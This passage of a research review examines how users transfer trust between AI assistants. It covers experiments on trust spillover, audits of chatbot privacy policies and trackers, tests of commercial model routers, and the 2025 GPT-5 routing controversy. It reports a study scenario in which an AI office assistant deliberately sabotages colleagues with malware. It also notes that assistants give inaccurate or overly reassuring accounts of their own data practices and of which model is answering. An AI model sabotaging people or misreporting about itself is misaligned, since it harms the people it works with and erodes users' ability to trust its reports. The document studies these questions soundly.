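The scenarios in these comparisons also never described a state where nothing had gone wrong, so some of the gap could reflect a belief that algorithms miscalculate benefits more often than people do. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in their later experiments by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average, and the gap remained.

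Moral judgements of one assistant can also carry over to others of its kind. In the first of two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis gave 720 people a story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either deliberately installed malicious software that wrecked its colleagues' work or installed ordinary software that caused no problems. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to act immorally. For chatbots, the average rating was 3.93 out of 7 after the sabotage story and 2.74 after the neutral one. For human assistants, the averages were 3.49 and 2.67. The increase did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

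In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI that committed sabotage, the rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans barely changed (4.05 to 4.15). People held the AI's behaviour against AIs in general even though it had its own name.

This generalisation seems harsh, since the word "AI" covers everything from chess programs to chatbots. But Manoli and colleagues changed several things between the two experiments, including the name. Participants had also never used Ezal, and the scale asked about AIs in general. Someone who has used Claude every day for a year might read the same story and think no worse of it.

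These moral ratings are the closest the experiments come to measuring judgements of confidentiality, because they concern intentions rather than competence. If one company's misuse of private chats made people suspicious of every assistant, they would misjudge the careful providers much as participants misjudged the AIs other than Ezal.

But the studies by Longoni and Manoli start from failures and show distrust spreading. The worry about look-alike assistants is mostly that people will trust them too much, for example when a good experience with a paid account leads someone to rely on a weaker free one. Evidence about failures doesn't settle this, because distrust may spread more easily than trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment by Richardson and colleagues that has the same limitation. Participants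 used several algorithms for tasks such as forecasting, and when one performed badly, they became less willing to use unrelated ones.

### Whether people expect one assistant to be good at everything

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expect "a more unified, single intelligence" from an AI than from another person. Seymour and colleagues seem to cite this experiment for the idea that people see separate AI agents as one intelligence, but its method supports only a narrower conclusion.

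In January 2023, 203 people in the United States answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they guessed their own score and that of a teammate, which was an AI for about half of them and a person for the rest. The researchers had matched the AIs and the people so that they did about equally well on each topic. Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each guess.

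Kelly and colleagues analysed the guesses with *item response theory*, which exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the paper's difficulty. If Ann scores 9 out of 12 on an easy paper and Ben scores 9 on a hard one, Ben is probably more able. The theory treats each score as depending on ability minus difficulty, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together. They applied this to the scores that participants *guessed* for their teammates, so it estimated how able each participant believed the teammate to be.

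They then compared two versions of the model, one that gave the teammate a single level of ability and one that gave it a separate level for each topic. The second predicted people's later guesses better, for both AI and human teammates. So people noticed that an AI had strengths and weaknesses, but they expected its abilities in different topics to be much more closely linked than a person's. People who thought a teammate was good at art history tended to think it was good at maths too, and this tendency was stronger for AI teammates, although their strengths and weaknesses were almost the same as the human teammates'.

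Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback corrected these expectations quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and slowly after that. At the end, people still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate humans.

This finding is about one AI's range of abilities, so it is relevant to what happens within a single chat window. If the employer's assistant quotes the health handbook correctly, its users may expect it to be equally good at interpreting chest pain. The experiment can't show that people treat separate AIs as one, because no participant judged two.

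*Human Learning about AI* (2024) adds that people judge an AI's overall ability by human standards of difficulty. They take failure at a task people find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad in general, and success at a task people find hard as strong evidence that it is good. This is a poor guide to a language model, which can be good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy.

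Biswas and colleagues measured how much people's judgement of an AI carries over from one task to the next. Each of 240 people decided 30 times whether to accept an AI's answer or act on their own, across grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the answers to fix the AI's accuracy on each task. Each additional 10 points in a person's estimate of that accuracy at the end of one task went with an additional 3 to 4 points in their estimate at the start of the next.

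Participants also learned slowly, changing their estimates of an assistant's accuracy by about half as much as the rules of probability required. Suppose someone thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time, about as firmly as if they had already seen ten of its answers. If only five of the next ten answers are right, their estimate should fall to 65% (13 right out of 20). Someone who moved half as far would end at 72.5%.

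Biswas and colleagues expect a rational user to start afresh with each new task. That seems too strict, since a company that builds a good grammar checker is somewhat more likely to build a good travel planner. A carry-over of 30% to 40% might be reasonable for a single model. The same carry-over between two companies' assistants would be harder to justify, but no participant in this experiment used assistants from two companies.

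People can judge two assistants separately when their roles are clear. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew made a mistake. When a webpage or a second chatbot with an expert role corrected it, participants blamed Drew and credited the other source. Drew kept its credibility only when it corrected the mistake itself. This matches the older finding that operators of simulated process plants didn't lose trust in one controller because another was faulty.

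Participants in both studies knew which system had failed. Someone who uses four assistants in similar windows may not remember which one gave the bad answer last week, and someone whose provider uses a router to choose the model for each request may never have known. None of these studies tested memory over days or weeks, when similar windows seem most likely to cause trouble.

### The missing experiment

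To test the claim directly, researchers would need two assistants of unequal quality and control over how alike they look. Suppose A is right 95% of the time and B 70%, as in the earlier example. Each participant puts ten questions to each assistant, finds out after every answer whether it was right, and finally estimates how often each assistant is right. The researchers assign people at random to one of three groups:

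1. **Same design.** A and B have identical windows, apart from a small name at the top.
2. **Different designs.** A and B have their own colours and layouts, which stay the same throughout.
3. **Different designs, same system.** The windows look different, but B's system runs behind both of them.

Ten questions per assistant would be enough for most people to notice the difference in accuracy, because B would make more mistakes than A for about 90% of participants. The experiment tests whether they remember which assistant made the mistakes and use this when deciding which one to trust. The main measure is a person's trust in A minus their trust in B, which would be 25 points if their trust matched the assistants' accuracy. The figures below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

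| If this is true | Trust gap, same design | Trust gap, different designs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar windows blur people's judgement | 3 points | 15 points |
| People lump all AI together, whatever it looks like | 3 points | 3 points |
| Names are enough to keep assistants apart | 15 points | 15 points |

The group with one system behind two designs should trust both assistants about equally. If they don't, the designs are, as a side effect, creating unfounded differences in trust, as the four characters did for the Indian health workers.

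The experiment would not be expensive. If the trust gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The total of 750 is only slightly more than Manoli and colleagues had in their first experiment.

The experiment would need a second part a few days later, when participants come back and choose one of the assistants for an important question. In a half-hour laboratory session, participants can easily remember which window is which. A follow-up would be closer to ordinary life, where people go back to an assistant after using others.

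An experiment on confidentiality would need a different design, because users get no feedback about what happens to their words. Participants could read at the start that one assistant deletes conversations after 30 days and that an employer can read everything typed into the other. After some unrelated tasks, the researchers would ask who can read what in each window, and would measure how much people reveal when a question calls for personal details. Similar windows should do more harm here than they do with reliability, because wrong answers can remind people which assistant is weaker, but after they close the policy, only the window can remind them who can read what they type.

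No experiment of either kind is known, although one may exist. AI companies could easily run one on their own users and would not have to publish it. None of the experiments described here included a question about who could see participants' conversations.

Several studies have done part of this. Anderl and colleagues removed the brands but kept the answers identical, so participants had no difference in quality to detect. He and Liu varied the design but kept the same system behind it, much like the third group above, but each participant used only one design. Longoni and colleagues varied how similar two algorithms were, but only by describing them differently.

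*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) studies chatbots that advise on cybersecurity policy. In its pilot, participants set up firewalls, antivirus software and passwords, with good advice in some tasks and bad advice in others. One followed inaccurate advice about antivirus software and was glad to get "a straight answer". Another's trust in the chatbot was "shattered". The pilot was tiny and mainly tested the procedure, but it suggests that people would react strongly enough to bad advice for the full experiment to measure, and that some would still follow advice they doubted. Researchers should therefore record what participants do as well as how much they say they trust each assistant.

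## Audits of what deployed assistants do

To run the missing experiment, researchers would need two assistants whose differences they already knew. With real products, someone first has to find out how the products differ. A user who trusts ChatGPT and Gemini equally is mistaken only if one of them deserves more trust.

Outsiders can read what a company publishes about its product, record what its website or app sends from the user's device, or put test questions to the system and grade the answers. None of these methods gives them access to the company's servers, so they can confirm that a company promises to delete a chat but not that it deletes it.

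### Five companies' rules in February 2026

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the rules for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected the companies' privacy policies, help pages and settings screens between 1 and 23 February 2026. He considered only the rules for adults typing into the companies' own apps and websites on free or personal paid accounts.

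| Assistant | Trains on personal chats by default | What opting out costs the user | How long the company may keep reviewed or flagged chats | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Nothing; old chats stay visible | No separate period given | US test on the two cheapest tiers |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Saved chat history | Up to 3 years | None |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Nothing stated | Up to 2 years | None |
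| Grok | Yes | Nothing stated | No separate period given | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | No period given | None disclosed |

In his summary, Christakis describes training on users' chats as the default at every major provider, although his table lists DeepSeek's default as unclear. The table shows training as the default at the other four, so trust transfer would not have misled a user who knew ChatGPT's default and assumed the same of Gemini, Claude and Grok.

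The assistants differed more once a user tried to opt out of training. ChatGPT users could switch off training and keep all their old chats. In Gemini, the switch that stopped training also stopped the service saving chats, so someone who wanted to return to a conversation about their heart later had to leave it on. Anthropic could store Claude conversations in its back-end systems for up to five years if users allowed training, and for 30 days if they refused. Deleting a conversation overrode the five-year period.

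On ChatGPT and Grok, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply allowed the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Few users would guess this, and for Grok, Christakis found the warning on a help page but not on the screen where people opt out.

All five companies reserved the right to let people read chats. Suppose the person with the tight chest typed their question into Gemini in March 2026 and deleted the chat a day later. If a reviewer had already selected it, Google could keep a copy, detached from the person's account, until March 2029. If the person had used Claude, Anthropic would normally have removed the deleted chat within 30 days. If its safety software had flagged the chat, which is unlikely for a question about chest pain, Anthropic could keep the text until 2028 and the software's score until 2033. None of the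 five companies told users whether a particular chat had been selected.

According to Christakis, only Gemini warned users in its interface against typing confidential information. But the warning he quotes, in which Google tells users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", comes from the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub. This is a help page, so a person could use the Gemini chat window every day without seeing it.

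In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues also found a warning of this kind in the OpenAI documents they read in 2025. Google's warning was blunter and easier to find, but the two companies differ less than Christakis's account suggests.

Detaching a chat from an account doesn't make it anonymous, because people describe themselves in what they type. King and colleagues cite reporters' interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta and said they routinely saw identifying details. The reporters identified at least one person from the material they saw.

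### What King and colleagues add

King and her colleagues at Stanford examined six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened a new account with each assistant to collect any documents it showed new users. They found 28 documents in total. Team members sorted the contents by hand, and a second person checked each member's work.

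The team concluded that all six companies appeared to train on personal chats by default. The conclusion about Amazon is based on a notice in the chat window, because the company's written policies did not mention training. The conclusion about Anthropic is based on a change the company announced in August 2025, after the team had read its policy.

The companies varied more in how they handled particular kinds of data. Microsoft stated that it did not train on the contents of files uploaded to Copilot, whereas Google stated that it might train on uploaded files. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training. Microsoft and Meta reserved the right to train on data from their other products, such as Bing searches or Facebook photos.

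The researchers recorded that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats indefinitely and that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did not. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three months or three years. Elsewhere, they write that all six appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations. The paper is also inconsistent about Google's opt-out, which its table lists as available but its text describes as unclear. The five trained researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone and still struggled to pin down the rules, so an ordinary user is unlikely to do better.

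Policies also show what companies allow themselves to do, which may be much more than they actually do. When a company's policy said it "may" train on chats, King and colleagues assumed that it did, unless the company ruled it out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it is weaker as a measure of how much companies differ. Two companies' policies could have the same wording while one company's reviewers read one chat in a hundred and the other's read one in a million.

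### Same product, different account

Both audits cover personal accounts, but companies' use of chats for training differs most between personal and business accounts. King and colleagues found that companies usually excluded business customers' data from training unless the customer opted in. The chest question could therefore become training data if typed into a personal ChatGPT account but not an employer's, although the chat windows are almost identical.

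That doesn't make the employer's account more private in every respect. Christakis cites an analysis by NordVPN, which sells privacy software, that lists administrators of business accounts among the people who may be able to see ChatGPT conversations. Whether the provider trains on the conversation may matter more to a user asking about a football injury, but the employer's access probably matters more if the question could affect a promotion.

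Paying for a personal account did not always keep a user's chats out of training. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both trained by default on chats from all their personal tiers, including the most expensive. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, found that Mistral, a French developer, trained on data from its free tier but not from its paid one. The man in the 2023 interviews who thought his ChatGPT subscription kept his chats out of training was wrong about ChatGPT, but would have been right about Mistral's paid tier.

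OpenAI's payment tiers did differ in advertising. In February 2026, it began testing ads below replies for US adults on the Free and Go tiers, but not on Plus or Pro. By default, OpenAI could use past chats and stored memories to choose the ads. It ruled out ads next to conversations about health, so the chest question should not have brought up an ad for heart pills. But Christakis points out that OpenAI did not clearly promise to keep sensitive chats out of its profiling in general.

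Even the same assistant from the same group of companies could come with two sets of rules. People can use Grok inside the social network X or in a separate app from xAI, the company that developed it. Each has its own policy and its own setting for opting out of training. A person who opted out in one could reasonably have assumed that the choice applied to the other, because both are called Grok.

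The rules also depended on where the user lived. In Europe, turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting left its personalised features working, but elsewhere it disabled the ones that relied on saved chats.

### Apps built on another company's model

The owner of the heart helper rents its model from another firm. Tao and colleagues found that Anthropic's privacy policy did not apply to people using another company's app that ran on Claude. DeepSeek's policy similarly excluded apps that developers built on its platform. A careful user who discovered that the heart helper's model was Claude might therefore feel reassured by a policy that didn't cover the app.

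These exclusions follow a distinction in European data protection law. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, while a *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a start-up builds an app on Claude, the start-up is normally the controller and Anthropic the processor. The start-up holds its own copy of its customers' chats, so Anthropic cannot promise them that the start-up will delete it. Users therefore need to check the start-up's policy, which may be much weaker than Anthropic's or may not exist.

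*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) shows how poor such policies can be. It audits custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions and offer inside ChatGPT's window. Some include *Actions*, plug-ins that send data to an outside service. In May 2024, the researchers collected 119,274 custom GPTs and the 4,592 Actions those GPTs used.

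Each Action has a written description of the data the model should send it. Wu and colleagues labelled 1,000 of these descriptions by hand and used GPT-4o to classify the rest. They found requests for 145 types of data. A fifth of the Actions collected ten or more items, and 9.1% of GPTs included an Action that collected passwords or other security credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this.

They also compared the descriptions with the privacy policies that developers had to publish for Actions. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected. For example, one developer denied in its policy that it collected customers' personal information, but its Action requested the user's level of fitness.

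Deleting a conversation in ChatGPT might not have deleted what an Action had already sent to an outside service, and OpenAI would not necessarily know what that service had stored.

The researchers relied on the descriptions and did not run the Actions, so an Action that asked for a location might rarely have received one. The percentages describe the early months of OpenAI's store, so they are too old to show how today's plug-ins behave. The later audits by Christakis and by King and colleagues concentrated on the assistants, so the evidence on connected services remains weak.

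### What the website sends to other companies

All five companies in Christakis's comparison promised in some form not to sell users' data. They could still share chats with firms that work for them, such as cloud hosts and customer support contractors. Christakis considers most of this sharing legitimate, and some of it good for privacy, but users had no easy way to find out which of these firms could read their chats.

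In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a 2026 study led from the IMDEA Networks institute, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined the software of nine AI assistants and recorded the data it sent out while running. They tested the websites of all nine, and the Android apps of the eight that had one, under different cookie choices and subscription tiers.

The researchers looked for *trackers*, software from other companies that website owners install to measure visits or target advertising. Every service had at least one, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in all. On six of the nine websites and in three of the eight apps, these organisations received material from the conversation, such as its title, its web address, the user's messages or screenshots. They often also received an identifier that could link this material to a particular person.

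A conversation's title can reveal a good deal, because assistants usually generate it from the user's first message. An advertising company that received the title "Chest tightness on stairs" would learn most of what the person told the assistant.

Many assistants give each conversation a permanent web address so that users can return to it or share it. Some of the services in the study did not check who was requesting the address, so the operator of a tracker that received it could use it to read the whole conversation.

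Six of the nine websites passed on conversation material and three did not, but users cannot tell from the chat window which group a website belongs to. The same service could also behave differently on its website and in its Android app. At least five of the eight services with Android apps passed on material through their websites, since at most one of the six websites belonged to a service without an app. Only three did so through their apps, so at least two services passed on material from the website but not from the app.

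Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies. Most people click through cookie banners without thinking of them as decisions about confidentiality, and they may well accept cookies on the website of an assistant they later use for medical questions.

The audit is better evidence of what services do than any policy, because the researchers saw the data leave the device. But the count doesn't show how often material leaked or what the tracking companies did with it, and they may not have read the conversations they could access. The researchers reported the problems to the companies and to data protection authorities, so some services may have fixed them.

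### How quickly the rules change

Tao and colleagues used an internet archive to collect old versions of companies' privacy policies up to August 2025. They found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, and 13 of Anthropic's between February 2023 and May 2025. Each company therefore published a new version about every ten or eleven weeks, though the archive may have missed some. At that pace, a company would have revised its policy about four times between Christakis's audit and December 2026. Many revisions are minor, but his table is best read as a record of February 2026.

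Some changes make what users have learned about an assistant wrong. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on personal chats only if users agreed or sent feedback. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study had chosen Claude for emotional support because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time. After the change, the chat window looked the same, but Anthropic trained on personal chats unless users opted out.

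Anthropic disclosed the change in a notice that included the new setting and required existing users to respond. Someone who clicked through without reading it could still believe for years that the old rules applied. The similarity between different assistants' chat windows had little to do with this mistake, which concerns a single assistant. But a window that looks the same after the rules change gives the user no later reminder.

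OpenAI's approach to advertising changed just as quickly. In May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort, but the company began testing them 21 months later. By the time Oliveira and colleagues wrote their paper, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working with the advertising company Criteo.

The policies also take effort to read. All the versions that Tao and colleagues collected averaged 3,346 words, about 50% longer than the average website policy in 2019. By a standard readability measure, the typical 2025 policy required nearly 16 years of education. About three-quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might". Companies also seemed to borrow and adapt one another's clauses, so their policies, like their interfaces, look alike.

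### Which model gets the question

Reliability depends first on which model replies, and a router can change that with every question.

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in August 2026. Companies can rent these routers to put behind their own products. The routers are meant to save money by sending easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. The researchers tested 14 combinations of router and setting, giving each one 800 questions in subjects including maths, coding and general knowledge. They recorded which model the router chose, then obtained that model's answer themselves and marked it.

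| Router and setting | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 questions | Different models chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (beta), medium | 73.5% | $9.54 | 7 |
| OpenRouter (beta), extra high | 79.8% | $56.62 | 10 |
| Microsoft Azure, balanced | 72.8% | $15.69 | 13 |
| Microsoft Azure, quality | 79.3% | $52.09 | 10 |
| Orca, adaptive | 71.0% | $29.23 | 96 |
| Nadir, two tiers | 81.1% | $119.87 | 2 |

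The company that installs the router chooses the setting, and its customers never see it. Moving from Microsoft's "quality" setting to its "balanced" one would cut the cost by 70% and produce between six and seven more wrong answers per 100 questions on this test. That is about twice the 3.4-point gap between the programming interface and the chat window in the earlier tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

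The setting is a business decision, but the choice of model for each question should depend on the question. The researchers defined a question's difficulty as the share of 26 models that got it wrong, and tested whether harder questions went to stronger models. Their measure, *gamma*, uses pairs of questions that differ in difficulty and went to models of different ability. It is the share of pairs in which the harder question went to the stronger model, minus the share in which it went to the weaker one. A perfect router would score 1, and one that ignored difficulty would score about 0.

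No setting scored above 0.18. At that score, the harder question went to the stronger model 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Several settings scored below zero.

Five settings also tended to use cheaper models for questions that needed long answers, although these questions were usually harder. Expensive models cost more for longer answers, so a router can save money by using them mainly for short ones.

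The usual way of judging routers encourages this behaviour. Developers look for the most correct answers at the lowest cost, so a strong model is worth paying for only where it is much more likely than the weak one to be right. The researchers use item response theory, as Kelly and colleagues did for trivia scores. With θ for a model's ability and *d* for a question's difficulty, the formula is:

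chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − θ))

Suppose the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak one an ability of 0.

| Question | Difficulty | Strong model | Weak model | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| Middling | 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Very hard | 5 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

A router that can afford to use the strong model only once should use it on the question of medium difficulty and send the very hard question to the weak model, which will almost certainly get it wrong.

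Wang, White and colleagues argue that users would rather have the best model attempt their hardest questions, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had replied. The first claim is debatable, since the strong model in the example is also wrong 95% of the time. Telling the user that the question was very hard would probably help more than switching models. But as the second claim suggests, a chat window that looks the same whichever model replies takes away the user's chance to ask again elsewhere.

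None of the routers did better than a random mix of two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, that cost the same. Most did significantly worse, by up to 10.5 points. This result depends partly on the quality of those two models. On the whole test, Gemini scored 1.6 points below Opus 5 at 4% of the cost.

A cheap model is therefore not necessarily a bad one, and a user who learned only that a router had sent their question to a cheaper model could worry needlessly. Whether the worry is justified depends on the model. The paper's figures for mixtures of models imply that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, answered about 55% of the questions correctly on its own at its low setting, compared with about 83% for Opus 5. That gap is slightly wider than the one between the imaginary assistants A and B, and a company could offer either model through the same chat window.

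OpenRouter's main router classified each question by type and picked a model according to which ones OpenRouter's other customers had used most for that type in the previous seven days. The choice could therefore have little to do with the person asking. The model that handled a chest question could change from one week to the next because programmers and marketing departments elsewhere had started using different models.

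The tests have several limits. They used single-message questions from published English benchmarks, whereas real users ask follow-up questions. The researchers had also built their own router, although they admit that it did no better than random choice. ChatGPT's router was not among the six, and its designers may have solved problems that these companies have not. The study is best evidence about products from smaller companies, whose reliability users are also least able to learn about from test scores or the news.

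### Asking the assistant about itself

On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked all five assistants in his study how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would leak to other users or appear in future replies.

All five assistants first described the risk as very low, extremely low or negligible. They then said that companies could train future models on the chats, and that those models might repeat distinctive ideas. ChatGPT rated the risk higher for new concepts with their own names. DeepSeek advised against sharing anything the user would not want to see "on a public blog". All suggested precautions, such as opting out of training or using a private mode, and several suggested running a model on one's own computer.

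The first line alone would have reassured users about every assistant, but reading to the end would have made them more careful.

The answers differed in how much information they gave about the assistants' own services. Claude gave the date of Anthropic's policy change, the storage periods and where to find the setting, all of which a user could check. Grok mentioned an incident in which about 370,000 chats appeared in search engines. DeepSeek described a case of confidential project information resurfacing in a separate session. None of them mentioned research in which models reproduced long passages of their training data.

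Christakis asked one question, once, and did not score the answers for accuracy. He warns that models invent facts about their own data practices, and he took his findings about the companies from their documents. His test still shows that five assistants with similar interfaces gave similar reassurance about services with different data rules.

Asking an assistant which model it runs on has the same weakness. A model's information about its own name comes only from its training or from text such as the system prompt. A company can leave the name out of that text or put in the name of its own product. The heart helper might correctly give its name as "HeartHelper" and have no information about whose model it uses.

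Routers are a better source than the model itself for finding out which model wrote a reply. When Wang, White and colleagues sent a question to one of the six routers, they could see which model it had picked, so a company that uses such a router could easily display the name beside each reply. They had to leave out another service, Sakana Fugu, because it did not show even paying customers which model it had picked. A company that built its product on Fugu could not tell its users which model had replied.

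The study did not check the names, however. The researchers accepted the model name the router reported and bought that model's answer separately, so they would not have detected a service that named one model and supplied another.

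## Incidents: when users found out what they had been trusting

The August 2026 test of six commercial routers did not include ChatGPT's, the one most people have used. OpenAI put it behind the chat window on 7 August 2025, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from things that went wrong and OpenAI's explanations afterwards.

### One name for several models

Before that day, paying ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Sam Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess", according to Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). GPT-5 replaced it with what OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) calls "a single auto-switching system". Paying users could still select the slower "Thinking" version themselves.

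GPT-5 was a group of models, some quick and cheap, others slow and expensive, and the router picked between them. OpenAI explained this in its launch post and in the *system card*, the technical document that companies publish about a new model's tests and risks, but the chat window showed only one name. Goldman reported in Fortune that many users still assumed GPT-5 was one model.

In a post on 8 August, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Altman explained that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the previous day, so GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose models and to make it clearer which model was answering.

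Altman did not say which model had been replying during the fault, but presumably the faster model was getting questions that needed the slower one. People who tried GPT-5 on a hard problem that day saw a poor answer labelled "GPT-5" and had good reason to blame GPT-5. This is the loss of specificity that Lee and See describe. Anyone who gave up on GPT-5 that afternoon and missed Altman's post would have kept a low opinion of it because of the fault.

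Users also objected to OpenAI removing the older models without a notice period. According to another post by Willison (2025), conversations started with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5, and those started with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking. A user could return to a months-old conversation, in the same window with the same history above it, and get a reply from a different model.

Many users noticed at once when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer called the change a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% mentioned depending on the model for work, and one user called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers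 in particular objected to losing the right to choose their own tools.

Familiarity with GPT-4o probably helped users notice the switch to GPT-5. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. Someone who first signed up that week would have had nothing to compare GPT-5 with.

OpenAI reversed much of the change within days. On 12 August it let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, and returned GPT-4o to the menu, but only for paying users. Three days later it gave GPT-5 a warmer manner.

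The company had reasons for the router besides saving money. Most people don't know whether their question needs a slow model, and a menu of technical names doesn't help them decide. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that it also lets companies keep using older models for facts that don't change, and thought the idea had a future but was far from trivial to make work. The AI news site The Decoder reports that the router's opacity led many users to suspect OpenAI of quietly steering expensive requests to cheap models. Users had no way to check this, and OpenAI could not easily disprove it.

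### Sensitive messages sent to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had followed its safety rules more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

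Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o began to notice replies that did not sound like it. According to The Decoder, users identified a variant named "gpt-5-chat-safety", and one person's technical review of the routing found that even harmless messages often went to the stricter model if they were emotional or personal, or asked the assistant about its own character. ChatGPT did not notify people when this happened. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, added that nobody could turn the routing off, and quoted a user who called the model menu "basically UI theater".

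Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. He said that the router worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked". Seven weeks earlier, Altman had promised more openness about which model was answering, but users still had to think to ask.

The advice to ask ChatGPT which model was active was also unreliable. In October, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that GPT-4o's fiction had become flat, in a thread titled *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. Another participant replied by quoting an OpenAI help article, which called a note under some replies, beginning "Used GPT-5", "the source of truth". According to the article, what a model wrote about itself could be mistaken. OpenAI's release notes of 3 October had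 repeated Turley's promise that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A user who followed that advice might have got a wrong name and been more confident about which model they were using than someone who never asked.

The note existed by about the middle of October, though OpenAI's release notes for September and October don't record when it appeared. It was easy to miss. A participant in the forum thread said the mobile app gave no sign of a switch, and the desktop version had a tiny icon that revealed the model only when the user pointed at it. The writer of another post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, did see the labels, but the menu at the top still read "GPT-4o", so the writer could not tell whether OpenAI had swapped the model or mislabelled the reply.

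In the October thread, users proposed different causes for the same flat prose. The original poster thought GPT-4o itself had got worse and, by their own criteria, scored its writing at 14 out of 14 before the change and 4 afterwards. Another participant thought GPT-5 was silently answering instead. A third was sure that OpenAI was saving money and pointed to GPT-5's lower prices, but someone replied that Google charged the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them were paying close attention, but none could settle the question from the chat window.

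### Why OpenAI sent those messages elsewhere

OpenAI had strong reasons to route messages from people in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had reported more than 700 million weekly users that September, so that is over a million people a week.

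Clinicians compared replies from GPT-4o and the 3 October version of GPT-5 in conversations chosen to be difficult. They judged that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies on self-harm and suicide, and 39% fewer on psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI ran the study itself. Even so, the evidence suggests that someone in crisis was safer with GPT-5, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. Users who chose GPT-4o for its warmth may have trusted it most in the conversations where it did worst.

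Complaints that harmless messages were rerouted are also compatible with good intentions. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages (both figures are invented), then out of 100,000 messages it would catch 45 of the 50 worrying ones and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Around 96% of the rerouted messages would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in measuring how common such conversations are.

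So the router could switch a novelist writing about guilt away from their chosen model many times for no good reason, even if it was working as its designers intended. The novelist's screenshots of harmless rerouted messages would be genuine, but they would not show that OpenAI was cutting costs.

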